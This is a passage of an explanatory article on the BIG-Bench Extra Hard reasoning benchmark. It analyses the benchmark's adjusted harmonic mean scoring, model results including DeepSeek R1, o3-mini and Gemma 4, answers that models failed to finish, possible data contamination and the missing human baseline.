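| Humour | Spot a funny change to a name | Pick the funniest caption for a cartoon from a description of it |

The changed alphabet and the invented English conflict with patterns a model has learned from ordinary text. In the shapes task, counting "L" commands no longer gives the answer, because the commands may draw more than one shape or none.

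BBEH has 4,520 questions, with 200 for each task except one about ambiguous pronouns, which has 120. A smaller version, BBEH Mini, has 20 from each task. BBEH's questions average around 4,000 characters, about six times as long as BBH's. Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers were also about seven times as long, a rough sign that the questions take more steps. Random guessing gets 8.4 percent of BBEH's questions right, compared with about 26 percent of BBH's.

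*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* acknowledges that this method biases the benchmark towards the failures of the two Gemini models. If Gemini had not used Python, the team might have kept the long expressions, which any model that did use Python would have solved easily. The method also makes it hard to compare the two models fairly with others, because the team kept changing tasks until those two did badly. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 20.2 percent on BBEH's main measure and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 44.8 percent, but some of that gap may come from how the team built the tasks.

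The tasks were also difficult for other developers' models. In the published task scores, o3-mini exceeds 70 percent on five tasks (four according to the paper's text), and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, does so on three. No general-purpose model exceeds 70 percent on any task.

### The adjusted harmonic mean

The team worried that an ordinary average would flatter a model that does very well on some tasks and fails others. Their main score is therefore the harmonic mean, which low values pull down sharply. It requires dividing by each task's accuracy, which is impossible when the accuracy is zero, so they add 1 to every accuracy first:

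$$\text{adjusted harmonic mean} = \frac{23}{\sum_{i=1}^{23} \frac{1}{a_i + 1}}$$

Here aᵢ is the percentage of questions in task i that a model answers correctly. The weakest tasks strongly affect the result, as DeepSeek R1's scores show.

| Task | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy + 1 | 1 / (accuracy + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object Properties | 0 | 1 | 1.000 |
| Temporal Sequences | 0 | 1 | 1.000 |
| Geometric Shapes | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.400 |
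| Buggy Tables | 4.5 | 5.5 | 0.182 |
| The other 19 tasks | 6 to 77 | 7 to 78 | 0.783 |
| Sum | | | 3.365 |

Dividing 23 by 3.365 gives R1's score of 6.8. The two zeros make up 2.0 of the 3.365. A model that scores zero on two tasks can get at most 10.4 overall, even if it answers every question on the other 21 tasks correctly. R1's micro average, the share of all questions it answered correctly, is 34.9 percent.

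If R1 had answered 10 of the 200 questions correctly on each of the two tasks where it scored zero, its harmonic mean would have doubled to 13.5, while its micro average would have risen by less than half a point. Raising its score on its best task from 77 to 100 percent would have taken 46 more correct answers but increased the harmonic mean by less than a hundredth of a point.

This sensitivity also makes the score unstable for weaker models. In August 2025, *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, from Inspect Evals, the UK government's collection of benchmark code, reported a new test of GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model. GPT-4o's harmonic mean rose from 6.0 in the original paper to 7.9, although its micro average fell from 22.3 to 21.5 percent. The harmonic mean rose because GPT-4o answered four more questions correctly, out of 600, across three tasks on which it had scored zero or close to it.

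The harmonic mean is a reasonable choice for someone who needs a model that can handle any kind of task, but it is unreliable for comparing models that score near zero on several tasks, because a few lucky answers can change their ranking.

### The first results

Two versions of the paper have different headline figures for the same results because they use different averages. The preprint gives harmonic means of 9.8 percent for the best general-purpose model and 44.8 percent for the best reasoning model. The conference version by Kazemi and colleagues, published in July 2025, gives micro averages of 23.9 and 54.2 percent. The table shows both averages for a selection of models, with some micro averages calculated from the published task scores.

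| Model | Type | Adjusted harmonic mean | Micro average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | General-purpose | 4.9 | 18.8 |
| GPT-4o | General-purpose | 6.0 | 22.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning | 6.8 | 34.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | General-purpose | 8.0 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | General-purpose | 9.8 | 23.9 |
| o3-mini (high) | Reasoning | 44.8 | 54.2 |

The "high" after o3-mini is a setting that makes the model reason for longer. R1 scores higher than every general-purpose model on the micro average but lower than both Gemini models on the harmonic mean.

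Reasoning models gained far more on some tasks than on others.

| Task | GPT-4o (%) | o3-mini (high) (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object counting | 6.5 | 90.0 | +83.5 |
| Scheduling across calendars | 0.0 | 68.5 | +68.5 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 5.5 | 73.0 | +67.5 |
| Causal understanding | 54.0 | 54.0 | 0 |
| Cartoon captions | 23.0 | 16.0 | −7.0 |
| Sarcasm | 38.5 | 24.0 | −14.5 |

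The big gains came on counting, planning and arithmetic, where a model can break a problem into steps and check each one. Writing out more steps helps less with judging whether a caption is funny. GPT-4o and o3-mini differ in more than their reasoning training, so comparing them isn't enough to establish the cause. But R1 shows a similar pattern, scoring 76.5 percent on counting and 46.5 percent on arithmetic while doing worse than GPT-4o on captions and sarcasm.

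The sarcasm scores are lower than the models' accuracy on individual replies, because each question contains three Reddit posts with replies and a model has to judge all three correctly. If a model's judgements are independent, o3-mini's score of 24 percent corresponds to about 62 percent accuracy on a single reply, and GPT-4o's 38.5 percent to about 73 percent. Both are above the 50 percent expected from random guessing, though o3-mini's is not far above it.

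Seven models of very different ability scored between 51.5 and 54.5 percent on causal understanding. They may all share the same weakness, or the answer key may be partly a matter of opinion, in which case better reasoning would not raise the score much.

### Answers that never arrived

Some models scored below random guessing. The team found that in most of these cases, the model could not finish its answer within the length of text it could handle. Its output broke down after a certain point, and the scoring program found no final answer.

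This happened even to strong models. R1 scored 1.5 percent on geometric shapes, below the 6.2 percent expected from guessing and the 41.5 percent scored by Qwen 2.5, a general-purpose model with only 7 billion parameters. On the scheduling task, R1 got nothing right, while Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, scored 9.5 percent. Unfinished answers therefore explain much of R1's low harmonic mean. Failing to finish is a real problem for anyone who wants an answer, but it doesn't show that the model would reason badly if it had room to finish.

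*What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) measures the problem in five open models, which anyone can download. The last column below shows the overall accuracy divided by the share of answers that the scoring program could read.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | No readable answer (%) | Median length (characters) | Accuracy on readable answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.9 | 42.9 | 2,076 | 14 |
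| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.3 | 4.3 | 2,091 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 17.2 | 34.9 | 7,458 | 26 |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | 20.2 | 49.6 | 17,043 | 40 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.1 | 58.3 | 19,316 | 46 |

Llama 3.3 70B has the highest accuracy overall but comes fourth when only readable answers count. The last column probably overstates what the reasoning models could do, since they are more likely to finish the easier questions. The two Llama models wrote answers of about the same length, yet the smaller model's were unreadable ten times as often, so length is not the only cause of unreadable answers.

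*ReSyn* (2026) tested a model with about 7 billion parameters on BBEH and found that it did worse than always giving the most common answer for each task. The paper's own training method, which uses automatically generated reasoning problems, raised the model's accuracy from about 11 to 14.3 percent, a relative gain of 27 percent.

### The rise since 2025

In April 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemma 4, a family of open models. According to the model card, the largest version, with 31 billion parameters, scored 74.4 percent on BBEH, compared with 19.3 percent for Gemma 3 27B, its closest predecessor in size.

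These figures appear to be micro averages, though they aren't labeled in the card. Gemma 3 27B's score is close to its micro average in the original paper, 18.8 percent, and far from its harmonic mean of 4.9 percent. Similarly, an earlier Google DeepMind page, *Gemini Diffusion*, from May 2025, lists 21.0 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is closer to that model's micro average in the paper (19.7 percent) than to its harmonic mean (8.0 percent).

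So the 74.4 percent is probably a micro average and should be compared with o3-mini's 54.2 percent. The rise is then about 20 points in 14 months. It looks larger on LLM Stats' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* page because the page lists 74.4 percent beside the paper's harmonic means, which range from 9.8 to 44.8 percent.

Smaller models improved a great deal too.

| Gemma model | Parameters (billions) | BBEH score (%) |
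|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 30.7 | 74.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 25.2, of which 3.8 active at a time | 64.8 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 | 53.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8, including 3.5 in lookup tables | 33.1 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 5.1, including 2.8 in lookup tables | 21.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 19.3 |

The 12-billion-parameter version nearly matches the best result of early 2025. The smallest version, which Google designed to run on phones, scores slightly higher than Gemma 3 27B and about as well as GPT-4o did in the original tests.

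Part of the jump from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 comes from reasoning. Gemma 4 can work through a problem before it answers, while Google ran Gemma 3 without this step. The model card doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from other improvements. In the original tests, o3-mini, a reasoning model, led GPT-4o by 32 points on the micro average, so reasoning could plausibly explain more than half of the 55-point gap between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B.

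Contamination is a smaller worry here than it was for BBH. Gemma 4's pre-training data, the large body of text it first learned from, ends in January 2025, a month before BBEH came out, so it should not include BBEH's own files. However, at least ten of the tasks draw on earlier datasets, some of them by members of the BBEH team, and the cut-off date does not rule out exposure in later stages of training.

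Google has not published Gemma 4's results by task, so its micro average of 74.4 percent could include complete failures on some tasks. A model could get every question wrong on five tasks and still reach that score by answering about 96 percent of the remaining questions correctly. Its harmonic mean would then be about 4, compared with about 75 if it scored 74.4 percent on every task. Gemma 4's harmonic mean is likely to be well above 4, but the published score is not enough to tell whether the model has the all-round ability that BBEH was designed to measure.

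Independent evidence is also scarce. In May 2026, LLM Stats listed nine models, apparently all Google's, and the developer had reported every score. Wizwand, another site that collects results, has a page called *Reasoning on BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that listed open models from other developers as of February 2026. The best of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored 37.8 percent, but the site does not specify which average it uses.

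Neither site lists a 2026 GPT, Claude or flagship Gemini model. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, an October 2026 description of the methods used by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, does not include BBEH among its current or retired tests. The strongest models would presumably score above 74.4 percent, since they are far more capable than an open model that runs on a consumer graphics card. They may already be close to saturating BBEH, but this cannot be checked without their scores.

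### The missing human baseline

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* gives no human score for the benchmark as a whole, either for an average rater or for the best one, though some of the causal questions come from an earlier study of how closely models' causal and moral judgements match people's. Nobody therefore knows whether an average person would score above or below 74.4 percent, and researchers cannot yet test the claim that models have "passed humans" on BBEH, as they could on BBH.

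A human baseline would also be harder to set than it was for BBH. The average rater already did badly on BBH's multi-step arithmetic. BBEH's version uses longer expressions and newly invented operations, so raters might get almost nothing right or nearly everything, depending on how much time the organisers gave them and whether they could use a computer. People might compare better with models on humour and sarcasm, where reasoning models gained least, so a single human average could hide tasks where people do much better than models and others where they do much worse.

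Human scores would also help show how high a model can score. Where careful experts disagreed with the answer key, their answers would help identify faulty or ambiguous questions, as the audit of three BBH tasks did. The caption task needs this check most, because its key comes from crowd ratings of what is funny, and a person with an excellent sense of humour could still disagree with the crowd.
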